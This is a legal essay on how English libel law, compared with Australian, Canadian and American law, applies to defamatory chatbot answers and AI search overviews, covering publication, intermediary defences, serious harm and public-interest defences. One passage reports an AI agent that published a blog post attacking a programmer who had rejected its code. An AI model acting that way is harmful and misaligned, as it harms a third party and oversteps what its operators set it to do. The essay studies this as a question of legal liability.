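Wills divides the people behind an output into the developer, the code intermediaries and the human user. A code intermediary is a business whose software sits between the model and the user. For example, a bank might buy a customer service chatbot from a software firm, which pays a developer for access to its model. The customer's question passes through the bank's website and the firm's software to the developer's computers, and the answer comes back the same way.

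An intermediary can influence a model's answer. In Wills's example, text added to the model's input calls a named person a terrorist, which may make the model more likely to defame that person even when the question is about something else. If the software firm had added such a sentence to its standing instructions, it would have contributed more to the libel than the developer. If it had only passed along the question and answer, it would resemble the providers in *Bunt*.

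The companies may have agreed among themselves who pays if somebody sues. Wills sets such contracts aside because they do not determine whom the claimant can sue. They also give no protection if the company that promised to pay is insolvent, and the developer of an openly released model may have no contract with the people who run it.

A user who types a question is normally just a reader, but one who supplies the accusation and asks the model to improve the prose is the author of most of the output. Someone who sets up an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, is also more than a reader. In *When AI Speaks for Itself*, Reingold, Danaher and Burns (2026) describe an agent that wrote and published a blog post attacking a programmer who had rejected its suggested code changes. They argue that under Canadian law, whoever gave the agent its role and objectives might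 have assisted in the publication, as might a company that failed to build in safeguards.

The most ambitious argument for AI companies is that no human composed the words. Libel law's categories are designed for statements that one person wrote and another may have edited. If a model outputs a false claim that an accountant went to prison, nobody decided to write it. On this view, the output has no author, and the company that delivers it is at most a distributor.

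A defendant can be liable for libel without having composed the words. A newspaper's owner, for example, is liable for articles it neither wrote nor read. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the same point about American defamation law. It cites Volokh's comparison of claims over model output with earlier claims over errors in the design or operation of machines, where nobody had meant to make the statement either. American claimants usually have to show at least negligence in such cases, but English claimants do not.

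English law can assign authorship of a text without finding anyone who chose the words. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which Wills also considers, treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating a computer-generated work as its author. This rule is about ownership and does not bind a judge in a libel case. It could also sometimes point to the user, whose request is one of those arrangements.

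A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information. Reingold and colleagues report that the tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the ruling does not settle who publishes a libel, though Reingold and colleagues think a court could extend it to libel claims.

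If the accountant cannot sue the operator, there is in practice no one else to sue, because the user only asked a question and the model has no money or legal personality. Eady warned in *Bunt* that a claimant's difficulty in recovering money from the real author does not justify suing someone who did not publish the words. But Bunt had three authors to sue. Where the company built and offered the system that produced the sentence, and no one else had ever made the accusation, only the company could be its author.

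Wills also raises the possibility that a libel is published when it enters a model's training data, even if no human reads it there. A model trained on text that calls someone a cheat may associate that person with other bad qualities, and people who rely on the model may then treat the person worse. Wills thinks the purposes of libel law could justify counting this as publication. That would extend the present rule considerably, since a model is not a person and no one has a reputation in its eyes.

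### Protection for those who carry others' words

An operator that has published an answer may still have a defence meant for intermediaries. The oldest statutory one is section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996, which the Court of Appeal set out in full in *Tamiz*. The defendant must prove that it was not the author, editor or commercial publisher of the statement, that it took reasonable care, and that it had no reason to believe it was contributing to a defamatory publication.

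The Act defines the author as the originator of the statement, except for a person who did not intend that it "be published at all", such as the writer of a private diary. A chatbot operator does intend its answers to reach users, although it did not foresee the particular answer complained of. Under the Act, a commercial publisher is a business that issues material to the public or a section of it. Google had not "issued" the blog comments in *Tamiz*, since other people wrote and posted them, but a chatbot operator sends out the answer itself. The operator could argue that one user is not a section of the public, but this would be hard to maintain for an AI overview that thousands of people see.

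Binns and Edwards describe the defence as available to authors, which seems to be a mistake, because the section requires the defendant to show that it was not the author. They see more promise in the section's list of people who do not count as authors, editors or publishers, such as printers and the broadcasters of live programmes. The list includes anyone who only operates a system by which a statement is "retrieved, copied, distributed or made available" electronically, and courts may extend it by analogy. An AI overview that quotes a forum post word for word might qualify, but the invented conviction did not exist until the model generated it, so the model could not have retrieved it. Eady doubted in *Metropolitan* that even Google's snippets would have passed this part of the test if Google had been their publisher.

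Binns and Edwards also think that AI companies can hardly claim to have no reason to expect libels when everyone knows that language models hallucinate. This may go too far, since Woolworth presumably knew that magazines occasionally contain libels and was still not liable for one it had no reason to suspect. The operator's position is weaker than Woolworth's, though, because it makes the product. In any case, once the operator had been notified of a particular output, it could no longer claim not to know what its model had generated.

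A complaint can end a distributor's common-law defence of innocent dissemination even when the statement is true. Google's lawyer argued in *Metropolitan* that a distributor should keep this defence until it knows that a defence of truth would fail. Eady rejected this because, outside the simplest cases, a distributor could not know whether a defence of truth would succeed. A complaint that the words are arguably defamatory is therefore normally enough to end the protection. In the bribery example, a host that receives such a complaint has good reason to remove the accusation, although it is true.

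Section 5 of the *Defamation Act 2013* protects the operator of a website when somebody else posted the statement there. The operator loses this protection if the claimant could not identify the person who posted it, sent the operator a notice of complaint, and did not get the response the rules require. The *Defamation (Operators of Websites) Regulations 2013* define the "poster" as the person who posted the statement. A chatbot's user posts only the question, so when the model's answer defames someone, the operator has no poster to identify or pass the complaint to.

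If a user copied the answer into a discussion forum, the user would have posted the words, so the forum's operator could use section 5, but the AI company could not. A developer whose model other people had downloaded could not use it either, unless the developer also ran the website where they posted the output. Hosts have a similar defence under the Electronic Commerce Regulations 2002, but it also fits chatbots poorly. Binns and Edwards explain that such rules protect a company that stores information its users provided, whereas a chatbot's users provide only prompts.

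Section 10 of the 2013 Act, *Action against a person who was not the author, editor etc*, instead removes the court's power to hear some claims. A claimant can sue someone other than an author, editor or commercial publisher only if it is "not reasonably practicable" to sue one of them. According to the *Explanatory Notes, Defamation Act 2013* (2013), Parliament wanted to limit claims against people who are not the primary publisher.

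Section 10 gives a chatbot operator little protection. It does not apply if the operator is the author or commercial publisher of the invented conviction. If the operator is neither, probably nobody else is, so the claimant cannot practicably sue an author or publisher instead, and the court may hear the case against the operator.

It is less clear who counts as the publisher of an AI overview. The operator might tell the man accused of harassment to sue whoever wrote the original forum post. He could answthat he is complaining about the overview, which the forum user did not write. Eady reasoned similarly about Google in *Metropolitan*, treating the snippet as a separate statement from the forum thread. The man's answer would be weaker if the overview had only copied the post.

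Section 10 is most useful to the developer of a downloaded model. If a solvent business in Leeds runs the model on its own website, the claimant can sue that business, and a court could not hear a claim against the developer unless the developer was also an author, editor or commercial publisher. If an anonymous user overseas ran the model, the court might be able to hear a claim against the developer, but the claimant would still need to show that the developer took part in publishing the answer. Wills suggests the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 as a possible template for rules on altered software. Under that Act, an insurer could escape liability for accidents caused by software changes it had forbidden. Parliament could similarly excuse a developer if somebody had altered its model in breach of its terms.

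### Australian and Canadian courts

Australian defendants also have to prove truth, but Australian courts have been more willing to treat search engines as publishers. Google's image search had linked Milorad Trkulja, a Melbourne man, with gangland figures. In *Trkulja v Google* (2012), a jury found Google liable for the period after his lawyers complained, and he received A$200,000. The judge rejected the reasoning in *Metropolitan*. In a passage quoted by Binns and Edwards, he said that search engines are automated but "operate precisely as intended by those who own them". Trkulja brought another claim, and in 2018 the High Court of Australia held that it was strongly arguable that Google had published its search results.

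Janice Duffy, a researcher in Adelaide, won A$100,000 from Google in 2015. Google's search results repeated claims from a complaints website that she stalked psychics, and Google did not remove them within a reasonable time after she objected. An appeal court upheld the decision. As in *Tamiz*, Google became liable by leaving the words in place once it knew about them.

The High Court of Australia went further in *Fairfax Media v Voller* (2021). Several media companies had posted news stories about Dylan Voller, a former youth detainee, on their Facebook pages, and members of the public added defamatory comments. The court held that the companies had published the comments by encouraging and facilitating them, whether or not they knew what the comments said. An English judge who followed this approach could easily treat a chatbot operator as a publisher, because the operator invites the questions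 and also produces the answers.

The High Court of Australia limited who counts as a publisher in *Google v Defteros* (2022). George Defteros, a Melbourne lawyer, sued Google over a newspaper article that its search results linked to. The majority held that Google had not published the article merely by helping people to find it. AI overviews usually contain links too. Under this reasoning, the operator would not be responsible for everything on a linked page, but the case does not protect it from liability for the sentences in the overview itself.

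Australian legislatures have since created exemptions for online intermediaries. NSW Legislation's *Defamation Act 2005* (2005) now exempts certain providers of caching, conduit and storage services, which hold or transmit other people's material. Since June 2025, Tasmanian Legislation's *Defamation Act 2005* (2005) has defined a digital intermediary as someone other than the "author, originator or poster" of the material. An AI operator would therefore have to show that its model's answer originated with someone else, which is much the same difficulty as under section 1 of the English Act of 1996.

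Canadian courts have been closer to the English view. In *Crookes v Newton* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada held that merely linking to a libel does not publish it, and in *Niemela v Malamas* (2015), a British Columbia court followed *Metropolitan*. Google has since lost a Québec case over search results, but Mondaq's *A Crack in Crookes* cautions that the large punitive award came under Québec's Civil Code, which does not apply in the rest of Canada.

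### Complaints about AI outputs

None of these search engine cases involved a language model, and the best-known complaints about AI have not yet settled who publishes a model's output. Brian Hood's complaint against OpenAI attracted worldwide attention in 2023 as a possible first AI libel case. He apparently dropped it in February 2024, according to Binns and Edwards, so no Australian court decided whether OpenAI had published ChatGPT's account of the bribery scandal.

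Another Australian complaint ended without a ruling because Google corrected the output. A *Sydney Morning Herald* illustrator had drawn a picture for a story about the disappearance of a three-year-old girl in 1970. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), Google's AI summary combined the illustrator's credit with the subject of the article and named the illustrator as the alleged murderer. The newspaper's credit line was accurate and it had made no such accusation, so it would be unfair to hold it responsible for the summary. In a case with a similar mixture of sources, a Munich court held that Google's overviews are Google's own statements, though it applied German law.

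In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac complained in December 2025 that an AI overview had wrongly described him as a sex offender, and that a First Nation near Halifax had cancelled his concert as a result. Google appeared to have confused him with another man. The cancellation would help him show that someone read the overview and believed it. In March 2026, Reingold and colleagues still wrote that AI defamation cases might begin soon in Canada, and no judgment on MacIsaac's complaint was known by December.

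Dave Fanning, an Irish broadcaster, sued Microsoft in Ireland after its MSN news portal carried an article about another broadcaster's trial for sexual misconduct, illustrated with Fanning's photograph. The article came from BNN Breaking, a website that used AI to produce news stories, and Fanning also sued BNN Breaking's publisher. Microsoft resembled a newsagent more than a chatbot operator does, because it displayed a finished article from another business. Unlike a telephone company, it also chose to show the article to its readers. No judgment in the case was publicly known by December 2026.

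Paul Tweed's proposed group action would raise the question of authorship more directly. The media law blog Inforrm explained in November 2025 that he planned to argue that chatbot answers are new material, outside the protection that section 5 gives to websites hosting their users' posts. He also intended to complain about the use of people's works to train models and about AI-written fake biographies sold through companies such as Amazon. His section 5 argument looks sound for a chatbot's own answers but is weaker for the biographies, since a bookseller that did not generate the text could try to rely on section 1 of the 1996 Act, at least until somebody complained. There was no sign by December 2026 that Tweed had filed the claim.

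## What readers take the output to mean and how much harm it does

Even if an operator has published a false answer, the claimant must show that it was defamatory. The court decides what the answer means by considering how a hypothetical reasonable reader would understand it, but whether it caused serious harm depends on the people who actually read it.

### The ordinary reasonable reader

People often understand the same sentence differently, but an English court gives it a single meaning. *Courts to Settle upon a single meaning if disputed* reproduces the passage from *Slim v Daily Telegraph* in which Lord Diplock traced this rule to jury trials. Jurors had to agree on the damages, which depended on the meaning, so they had to agree on the meaning too.

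Mr Justice Nicklin collected the principles that judges now apply to decide what a publication means in *Panagiotis Koutsogiannis v The Random House Group Ltd* (2019). The imagined reader can read between the lines but is not "avid for scandal", and considers the publication as a whole and in context. The publisher's intention is irrelevant, so it does not help an AI operator that nobody meant to accuse the claimant.

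In *Haviland v Lownie* (2021), the editor David Haviland sued a literary agent who had complained by email about his profile on the website of Reedsy, a firm that connects authors with editors. Mr Justice Nicklin said that an accusation of innocent or careless inaccuracy would not be serious enough to be defamatory. He held that the agent's first email was defamatory because he read it, largely on account of its accusatory tone, as alleging deliberate falsehood. He held that two later emails, which quibbled over whether Haviland "ran" a publishing company, were not defamatory. Similarly, a chatbot's statement that an accountant's figures contained errors may not be defamatory, but a statement that she falsified them is.

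To decide what a statement means, an English court imagines an ordinary reader who represents the people who would read the publication. A chatbot's answer may have only one actual reader, who might be a lawyer who knows that models invent cases or a teenager who believes everything on the screen. Only a few people at Reedsy received the emails in *Haviland*, yet Nicklin still asked how an ordinary reader would understand them. He said that what a particular recipient understood was irrelevant to meaning, though probably "highly material" to serious harm. A court would therefore probably interpret a chatbot's answer as an ordinary user would, and consider the actual user's expertise only when assessing harm.

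The setting can still change the meaning. In *Peck v Williams Trade Supplies Ltd Claimants written submissions 1* (2022), counsel argued that context and readership are particularly important when a statement goes to a targeted audience. With a chatbot, the context includes the user's question. A reasonable reader will take the accountant's conviction as fiction if the user requested a crime story with her as the villain, but will take the same words as a statement of fact if the user asked whether to hire her.

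Judges have already adapted the ordinary reader to social media. Nicola Stocker wrote on Facebook that her husband had "tried to strangle" her, and the trial judge took this to mean that he had tried to kill her. In 2019 the Supreme Court held instead that an ordinary reader would understand that he had grasped her by the throat, as JUSTICE's *Stocker (Appellant) v Stocker (Respondent) [2019] UKSC 17* explains. Doughty Street Chambers quotes the court's description of the social media user as "a new class of reader".

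Chatbot users may be another such class, but they probably don't read as loosely as people scrolling through Facebook. A chatbot's answer often resembles an encyclopedia entry, with full sentences, dates and sometimes sources, and the user has asked for the information.

### Warnings that the model may make mistakes

Chatbots often carry a warning that they may make mistakes. An operator could argue that a reasonable reader who sees the warning treats the answer as a guess to check rather than a statement of fact. English lawyers call a damaging passage and the words that neutralise it "bane and antidote", and a judge has to read them together.

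Volokh rejects this argument in *Large Libel Models*, on The Volokh Conspiracy. Even if users give up their own right to sue over errors by accepting the warning, they cannot give up the rights of the people the answers describe. A newspaper that accuses a named man of child abuse does not escape liability by adding that the report might be inaccurate. American law can also hold people liable for passing on a rumour, or for repeating a libel while saying they do not believe it. Volokh accepts that a label such as "fiction" may work, but notes that AI companies don't use one because it would be bad for business. They advertise their products as generally reliable while admitting some risk of error.

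Volokh was writing about American law, but the English repetition rule leads to much the same conclusion, that a doubt about the particular allegation helps the operator more than a general warning. If an answer says that one anonymous post accuses the accountant of fraud and that court records show no such case, a judge might well find that the answer does not allege guilt. A warning printed under every answer gives the reader no reason to doubt the allegation more than any other statement.

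After three people called the actor Laurence Fox a racist on Twitter, he called each of them a paedophile. He later relied on a version of the antidote argument, saying that any reasonable reader would see he was making a point about baseless accusations. As Lord Justice Warby recounted in *Simon Blake & Ors v Laurence Fox* (2025), the Court of Appeal accepted this only for his reply to Nicola Thorp, which was obviously a parody because it copied her tweet almost word for word and changed the accusation. The other two replies were short, carried no such signal, and were defamatory at common law. A chatbot's false claim that someone has a conviction normally carries no such signal either, because it looks just like the accurate sentences around it.

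Foreign courts have differed on how much weight to give readers' caution. The Georgia court in *Walters v OpenAI* gave weight to ChatGPT's warnings and to what the journalist using it already knew, while the Munich court granted an injunction against Google even though searchers could have checked the linked pages. Nataly Tedone, writing on Inforrm, expects warnings to matter less as people come to trust AI and stop verifying its answers. Tedone gives no survey figures to support this forecast.

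A court would not admit a survey of users as evidence of meaning, because it considers only the publication itself and facts that are common knowledge. It is common knowledge that chatbots make mistakes, but also that many people rely on them. Survey evidence could be more useful on serious harm, because there the court must consider whether actual readers believed the words.

### Proving serious harm

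English law used to presume that a libel had damaged the claimant's reputation, and the defendant could not rebut that presumption. *Jameel v Dow Jones* (2005), a separate case from the one about the Saudi monetary authority, concerned an online statement that a Saudi man had funded terrorism. The statement had reached only five people in England and Wales. The Court of Appeal kept the presumption but stopped the claim as an abuse of process because so little was at stake.

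Since section 1 of the 2013 Act took effect, a claimant must show as a fact that a statement has caused or will probably cause serious harm. Lord Sumption set out this test for a unanimous Supreme Court in *Lachaux v Independent Print Ltd and another* (2019). Bruno Lachaux had sued over newspaper articles that accused him of violence towards his wife and of wrongly taking their son from her. The court rejected his lawyers' argument that the words needed only a tendency to cause serious harm. Even a grave allegation may now fail the test if it reached few people, if none of them believed it, or if the claimant had no reputation among them to lose.

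Lachaux still won on this issue, without evidence from readers about how the articles had affected them. The trial judge inferred serious harm from the gravity of the allegations, the newspapers' readership, and the likelihood that the articles had reached people who knew Lachaux or would come to know him. Sumption confirmed that harm to his reputation among readers who had never heard of him also counted. This would help many people who sue over AI outputs, since a user who asks about an accountant has often not met her yet and may decide not to because of the output.

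The operator must therefore prove truth, and the claimant must prove serious harm. Warby explained in the Fox case that the standard for proving serious harm is the balance of probabilities, and that the old presumption of damage no longer applies under section 1.

A defendant generally cannot argue that other people had already damaged the claimant's reputation by publishing the same allegation. In the disputed accusation case, the operator could not rely on the original forum post to show that the overview did no further harm. But if the man says the overview lost him his job, he has to prove that the overview was a material cause. The operator could respond with evidence that his employer had read the forum.

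### Small audiences and companies

According to the law firm Gowling WLG, a statement published to only one person can cause serious harm, and wide publication does not always do so. If the only person who reads about the invented conviction is a bank manager considering the accountant's loan application, the damage could be severe. When there are so few readers, a court will want to know what they thought or did.

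In April 2026 the High Court struck out a parent's claim against the headteacher of a London school, who had sent the chair of governors two emails about her. One email said that she "threatens and intimidates" colleagues. Solicitors Journal's *Whittingham v Jones* reports that she had no evidence that the chair thought worse of her, treated her less favourably or forwarded the emails. The judge held that a court has much less room to infer serious harm when a statement has one recipient or a few identifiable ones. The claim also failed in the 2016 case *Bode v Mundell*, where the evidence showed that no one who read the emailed allegations believed them.

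A somewhat larger audience may not be enough either. *Defamation in the digital age* (Milliner, 2025) describes a claim over a Facebook post, seen by around fifty people, about a family dispute. According to Solicitors Journal's *Tattersall v Tattersall*, the judge was willing to assume about 200 readers but still struck out the claim. The allegations were incidental to the post, the readers had largely taken sides, and none of them gave evidence. By contrast, Garrett, the software engineer accused of harassment, relied entirely on inference. Simkins notes that an inference of serious harm may be "irresistible" when the words are grave, many people have read them and the claimant's reputation has been significantly exposed.

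*Walters* would probably have failed this test in England. Only one journalist received the false claim of embezzlement, and he realised it was wrong before acting on it. The presumption of falsity would not have helped Walters, because there was never serious doubt that the claim was false.

Companies that trade for profit find it harder to prove serious harm because of the financial loss requirement. Sumption said that this requires investigating the statement's effect on the business, so the gravity of the words is not enough. In 2025, in *CF & L Limited & Ors v Kieran Fraser & Ors*, the High Court criticised trading companies for failing to set out either the extent of publication or a proper case on serious harm.

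If a chatbot falsely tells users that a restaurant failed a hygiene inspection, some of them will eat elsewhere without telling the owner why. The owner may be able to show that bookings fell, but would have to separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of prices, the weather and a new competitor. If bookings recovered soon after the operator blocked the answer, that would help to show that the chatbot had caused the fall.

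### Finding out who saw an answer

Lachaux could use agreed figures for print runs, estimated readership and online users. A person defamed by a chatbot usually has no such figures. Because the chatbot's answers vary and go to users privately, she may hear about a false one only by chance. If the operator has kept logs, they may show who received the answer, but they rarely show whether those users believed it.

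A claimant has to set out the exact words and the extent of publication when she makes her claim. The parent in *Whittingham* hoped that the headteacher's documents would reveal more readers, but the judge dismissed this as speculative. An accountant with one screenshot could have the same difficulty. She needs the logs to show that her claim is viable, but a court may end the claim before she can get them.

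Courts can sometimes order a company that is not being sued to hand over a document. Brabners' *Pulp the fiction* describes a seller whose listing Amazon removed after someone reported its products as counterfeit. The seller obtained the private report through such an order and then sued over it. The missing listing showed that Amazon had acted on the report, and most people whom chatbots defame lack that kind of evidence.

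A claimant can also run her own tests on the chatbot. She cannot sue over answers that only she has read, but they are evidence of what other users probably saw. If 10 out of 200 test answers contain the invented conviction, the underlying rate is probably between about 3 and 9 per cent. She would need to ask neutral questions, since a prompt such as "Tell me about her fraud conviction" could produce far more false answers than ordinary users get. Tests of the current model are also weak evidence about a version the operator replaced last year.

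If a friend runs the tests for her, the answers reach another person, but the friend knows why she wants them and is unlikely to think less of her. The operator could also object that she arranged the publication herself.

### Repeated answers and the one-year limit

A libel claimant normally has one year to sue. Courts used to treat every publication of a statement as a new claim with its own year, so an article in an online archive could lead to a lawsuit long after it first appeared. Under section 8 of the 2013 Act, the *Single publication rule*, the year now starts when a person first publishes the statement to the public or a section of it. If the same person later publishes substantially the same statement, the year does not restart unless the manner of publication is "materially different".

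It is unclear whether a chatbot's answer to one user counts as publication to the public. If it does not, section 8 does not apply, and each new answer gives the claimant another year to sue. An operator could argue that it offers the chatbot to everyone and that its users receive the statement one at a time, like visitors to a website. This might defeat a late claim, but the operator would then find it harder to argue under the 1996 Act that it does not issue material to the public. An AI overview shown to everyone who searches for a name is much more clearly a publication to the public.

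The official notes to the *Defamation Act 2013* say that section 8 should cover content that has "changed very little", so that the essence of the statement remains the same. An answer that says the accountant served three years for fraud is substantially the same as one that says she served four, but differs substantially from one that says police once questioned her.

A victim may not discover the first answer until after the one-year period has ended, although the court can allow a late claim if that would be fair. A new one-year period may also begin if the operator moves the statement somewhere more prominent. The notes give the example of a story that was several clicks deep in a website and was then promoted to the home page. Moving a false claim from an occasional chatbot answer to an overview at the top of a search page looks like a similar change.

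### Fifty misled people or one sceptical reader

The number of people a chatbot misleads about someone is the number who ask about that person, multiplied by the share who receive the false claim and by the share of those recipients who believe it. For example, if 2,000 people ask in a year, 5 per cent of them are told of an invented conviction, and half of those believe it, the chatbot misleads 50 people that year. These figures are hypothetical, and the result varies with each of them.

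| Example | People who ask in a year | Receive the false claim | Believe it | People misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, well-known person | 2,000 | 5% | 50% | 50 |
| Chatbot, private individual | 20 | 5% | 50% | 0.5 on average |
| AI overview with stable wording | 2,000 | 100% | 50% | 1,000 |
| One sceptical reader | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0 |

If fifty people believe that an accountant went to prison for fraud, the harm could well be serious, especially if some of them were potential clients. The Facebook post in *Tattersall* also had about fifty readers, but its allegations were less central and most of its readers already had a view of the dispute. If the accountant sues only over publication in England and Wales, and only a fifth of the users are there, the number of relevant readers falls to ten.

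The court would also have to decide whether the 100 false answers are one statement with 100 readers or 100 statements with one reader each. English courts do not let claimants reach the threshold by adding together statements that each fall short of it. The judge in *Whittingham* refused to combine the two emails, but those emails said different things. In a 2023 decision on permission to appeal in *Amersi v Leslie*, Warby thought it arguable that a court could add up the harm from repeated publication of substantially the same statement.

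Whether a court considers the answers separately or together could decide the case. If each reader has a 50 per cent chance of believing the answer, the accountant cannot show that any particular reader probably believed it. But if the readers form their beliefs independently, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least 40 of the 100 believed it. Considering the answers together seems fairer when one product keeps generating the same accusation, because the operator would otherwise benefit from delivering it privately to each user.

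The serious harm test may stop more claims about AI outputs than the presumption of falsity lets in. Suppose 100 people complain about damaging outputs and, as in the earlier example, the evidence would leave the truth uncertain in 30 per cent of cases. If 60 people cannot prove serious harm, their claims fail even where the output is plainly false. The presumption then decides the issue of truth in only 12 of the remaining 40 cases. At 30 per cent uncertainty, the test stops more claims than the presumption lets in if it stops at least 24 of the 100.

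Nobody knows the proportion. It is probably high for chatbots, whose false answers often reach only a few scattered users the victim cannot identify, and much lower for AI overviews that many people see. The accountant could easily show that she was never convicted and still lose because she cannot find anyone who believed the false statement.

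## Defences that depend on the writer's belief

A newspaper that cannot prove an allegation true may still defeat a libel claim by showing that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest, that it gave an honest opinion, or that it wrote to someone with good reason to receive the information. If it made an honest mistake, it can also reduce the damages by apologising promptly. All these rules refer in some way to what the defendant believed or knew, but an AI company usually has no view about the sentence its model generated.

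### Publication in the public interest

The defence comes from the House of Lords' 1999 decision in *Reynolds v Times Newspapers*. Albert Reynolds, a former Irish prime minister, had sued over a *Sunday Times* article that accused him of misleading his parliament. The newspaper lost, partly because it had left out his explanation, but the judges accepted that responsible journalism on matters of public interest deserved protection even when a newspaper could not prove its story. Lord Nicholls listed ten factors for judging responsibility, including the seriousness of the allegation, the reliability of the source, the steps taken to verify the story, and whether anyone had asked the claimant for comment.

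Section 4 of the *Defamation Act 2013* replaced this defence. The defendant must show that the statement concerned a matter of public interest and that it "reasonably believed that publishing the statement complained of was in the public interest". A marked-up copy of the Defamation Bill shows that the test in an earlier draft was whether the defendant "acted responsibly in publishing" the statement. That wording would have suited AI companies better, because a company can test and monitor its product responsibly without forming a belief about any particular sentence. Canadian courts still use a similar test. Under *Grant v Torstar* (2009), a publisher has a defence if it diligently tried to verify an allegation on a matter of public interest. An operator that never saw the allegation would struggle to show even that it had tried to verify it.

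Section 4 requires a belief about the public interest, which a defendant can hold without being sure that the allegation is true. But the belief has to be reasonable, and that depends largely on what the defendant did to check. The first detailed ruling, *Economou v de Freitas* (2016), concerned a man whom police had arrested, but never charged, after a former girlfriend accused him of rape. After she died, he sued her father over statements to the media about the case, and lost. Farrer & Co's *Is it interesting* stresses how much weight the High Court gave to reasonable belief. The judge expected defendants to make inquiries that were reasonable for someone in their position, and he expected less of a bereaved father than of a journalist.

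The typical defendant is a professional journalist, as Lovell observes in *A closer look at the public interest defence* (2019), but the law has been adapting to bloggers without a journalist's training. It has also become more flexible about procedure. *Nowy Czas*, a newspaper for Poles in Britain, accused Jan Serafin of dishonesty and of using charities for his own gain, without first asking him about the allegations. Stewarts' *Serafin v Malkiewicz* reports that the trial judge still accepted the defence. The Supreme Court ordered a retrial in 2020, but held that Lord Nicholls's factors are not a checklist, according to the law firm Wiggin. An AI operator would therefore not fail automatically because its chatbot cannot contact people for comment, but it has the problem that nobody decided that publishing the allegation was in the public interest.

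Part of section 4 suits products that summarise other people's words. If a statement is an accurate and impartial account of a dispute involving the claimant, the court ignores the defendant's failure to verify the allegations. If a dispute was of public interest, an AI overview might qualify if it fairly set out both a harassment accusation and the man's denial, but would not if it repeated only the accusation. The operator would still have to prove the required belief.

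A belief can also stop being reasonable. *The Times* reported in 2006 that police were investigating corruption allegations against Gary Flood, a detective sergeant, and it left the article online after learning that they had found no evidence against him. In 2010 the Court of Appeal held the newspaper liable for the later online publication (Carpenter, *A Question of Balance*). The Supreme Court upheld the defence for the printed article in 2012, and according to the official notes to the *Defamation Act 2013*, Parliament intended section 4 to reflect the law in *Flood*.

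### Opinions that nobody held

Section 3 protects honest opinion. The statement must be an opinion, indicate its basis in general or specific terms, and express a view that an honest person could have held on facts that existed at the time. The defence fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion. For example, a theatre critic who describes a performance and sincerely calls it dreadful meets these conditions.

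The invented conviction is a statement of fact, so section 3 cannot protect it. But suppose a chatbot says that two clients have complained about the accountant and that she seems careless with money. If the complaints exist, an honest person might hold that opinion. The section does not expressly require the defendant to have known about them, so the operator could look for them after she sues. If the model invented the complaints, the opinion has no factual basis.

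Even if the complaints are real, the accountant could point out that nobody at the company held any opinion of her. The Act has a separate rule for a defendant that publishes an opinion "made by another person". Such a defendant loses the defence only if it knew or should have known that the author did not hold the opinion. An operator whose AI overview quotes a client's review could use this rule. But a model is not a person, so the operator could not use the rule for an opinion the model generated. The operator would be safer quoting a client who called the accountant a disgrace than displaying milder criticism generated by the model.

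Canadian law is more favourable to operators on this point. In *WIC Radio v Simpson* (2008), the Supreme Court of Canada asked whether anyone could honestly have expressed the opinion on the proven facts. The broadcaster Rafe Mair did not have to hold the opinion that listeners might take from his words, although malice would have defeated the defence. An operator could meet that test without finding an employee who shared the opinion in the model's output. Wills warns that minor differences between older English and Canadian rulings may have significant consequences once models generate text, and this seems to be one such difference.

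### Answering someone with a reason to ask

Qualified privilege protects a statement when the speaker has a duty or interest in making it and the recipient has a corresponding interest in receiving it. The duty can be legal, social or moral. The standard example is a former employer who answers a request for a reference. Volokh gives an example from American law on The Volokh Conspiracy, in which Alan can tell Betty about a rumour that her employee Charlie is a thief, but may be liable if he tells a stranger.

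Wills identifies a general rule that the privilege applies when a questioner appears to have a legitimate interest in the answer. A chatbot user who explains that he is about to hire the accountant and asks about her record appears to have such an interest, but a user who types only her name does not. An AI overview is shown to anyone who searches for her, whether or not they appear to have such an interest.

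The operator would also have to show its own duty or interest, which is difficult for a business that answers anyone who asks. In *Macintosh v Dun* (1908), the Privy Council refused the privilege to a company that sold reports on traders' creditworthiness for profit. Later authorities have allowed the privilege more readily, and *Summary of Defamation Law*, on the Canadian legal site vLex, lists credit reports alongside reference letters as privileged. A company that sells employers an AI tool for vetting job applicants would have a better claim to the privilege than the operator of a general chatbot.

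The claimant can defeat qualified privilege by proving malice. In *Horrocks v Lowe* (1974), the House of Lords protected a Bolton councillor who had attacked a rival at a council meeting, because he believed what he said, however prejudiced he was. Lord Diplock added that someone who does not consider or care whether a statement is true is treated like someone who knows it is false. A claimant could argue that, read literally, this covers an operator that never considered the statement. The operator probably has the stronger argument, because Diplock was discussing people who knew what they were saying, and it would be odd to call a company dishonest about words it had never seen. The claimant also bears the burden of proving malice.

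Another kind of privilege depends mainly on accuracy. The Defamation Act 1996, as amended in 2013, protects fair and accurate summaries of documents that courts release, official notices, and press conferences on matters of public interest, anywhere in the world. Malice defeats this defence too, and the publisher must usually carry a reasonable reply if the claimant asks. The publisher of an overview that summarised a foreign court's judgment about the bribes could rely on this privilege without proving that anyone paid them, as long as the summary was correct and named the right defendant.

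### Whose belief counts

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) discusses the mental states that many legal claims require. Wiggin's summary of the paper describes the risk of "liability gaps", in which nobody is liable for harm caused by an AI system, and the difficulty of proving that a person had the necessary knowledge. In English libel, this difficulty falls mostly on the defendant, because an operator relying on the public interest defence must show that somebody believed publication was in the public interest.

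The UK Human Rights Blog argues that these defences are unlikely to protect a fabricated output because an AI cannot prove that it believed anything. That conclusion is probably right, but the company is the defendant, so the belief that matters is the company's. A newspaper company has no mind either, so courts look to the journalists and editors responsible for the article, who can testify about what they believed. Simkins reports that the couple Matthew Garrett sued lost after calling no witnesses, for financial reasons. An AI operator could afford witnesses but would have nobody who could testify to having believed the output.

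According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, the draft UKJT statement similarly said that honest opinion and public interest were unlikely to be available unless a legal person had reviewed the output. With review, there would be someone to hold the belief these defences require, but Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that, under the final statement, anyone who manually reviews an output before publication is liable as an editor. This would matter little to a chatbot operator, which a court would probably treat as a publisher anyway. The amount of work is a bigger obstacle. If a chatbot gave a million answers about named people each day and each took a minute to read, the operator would need more than 2,000 people reading for eight hours a day.

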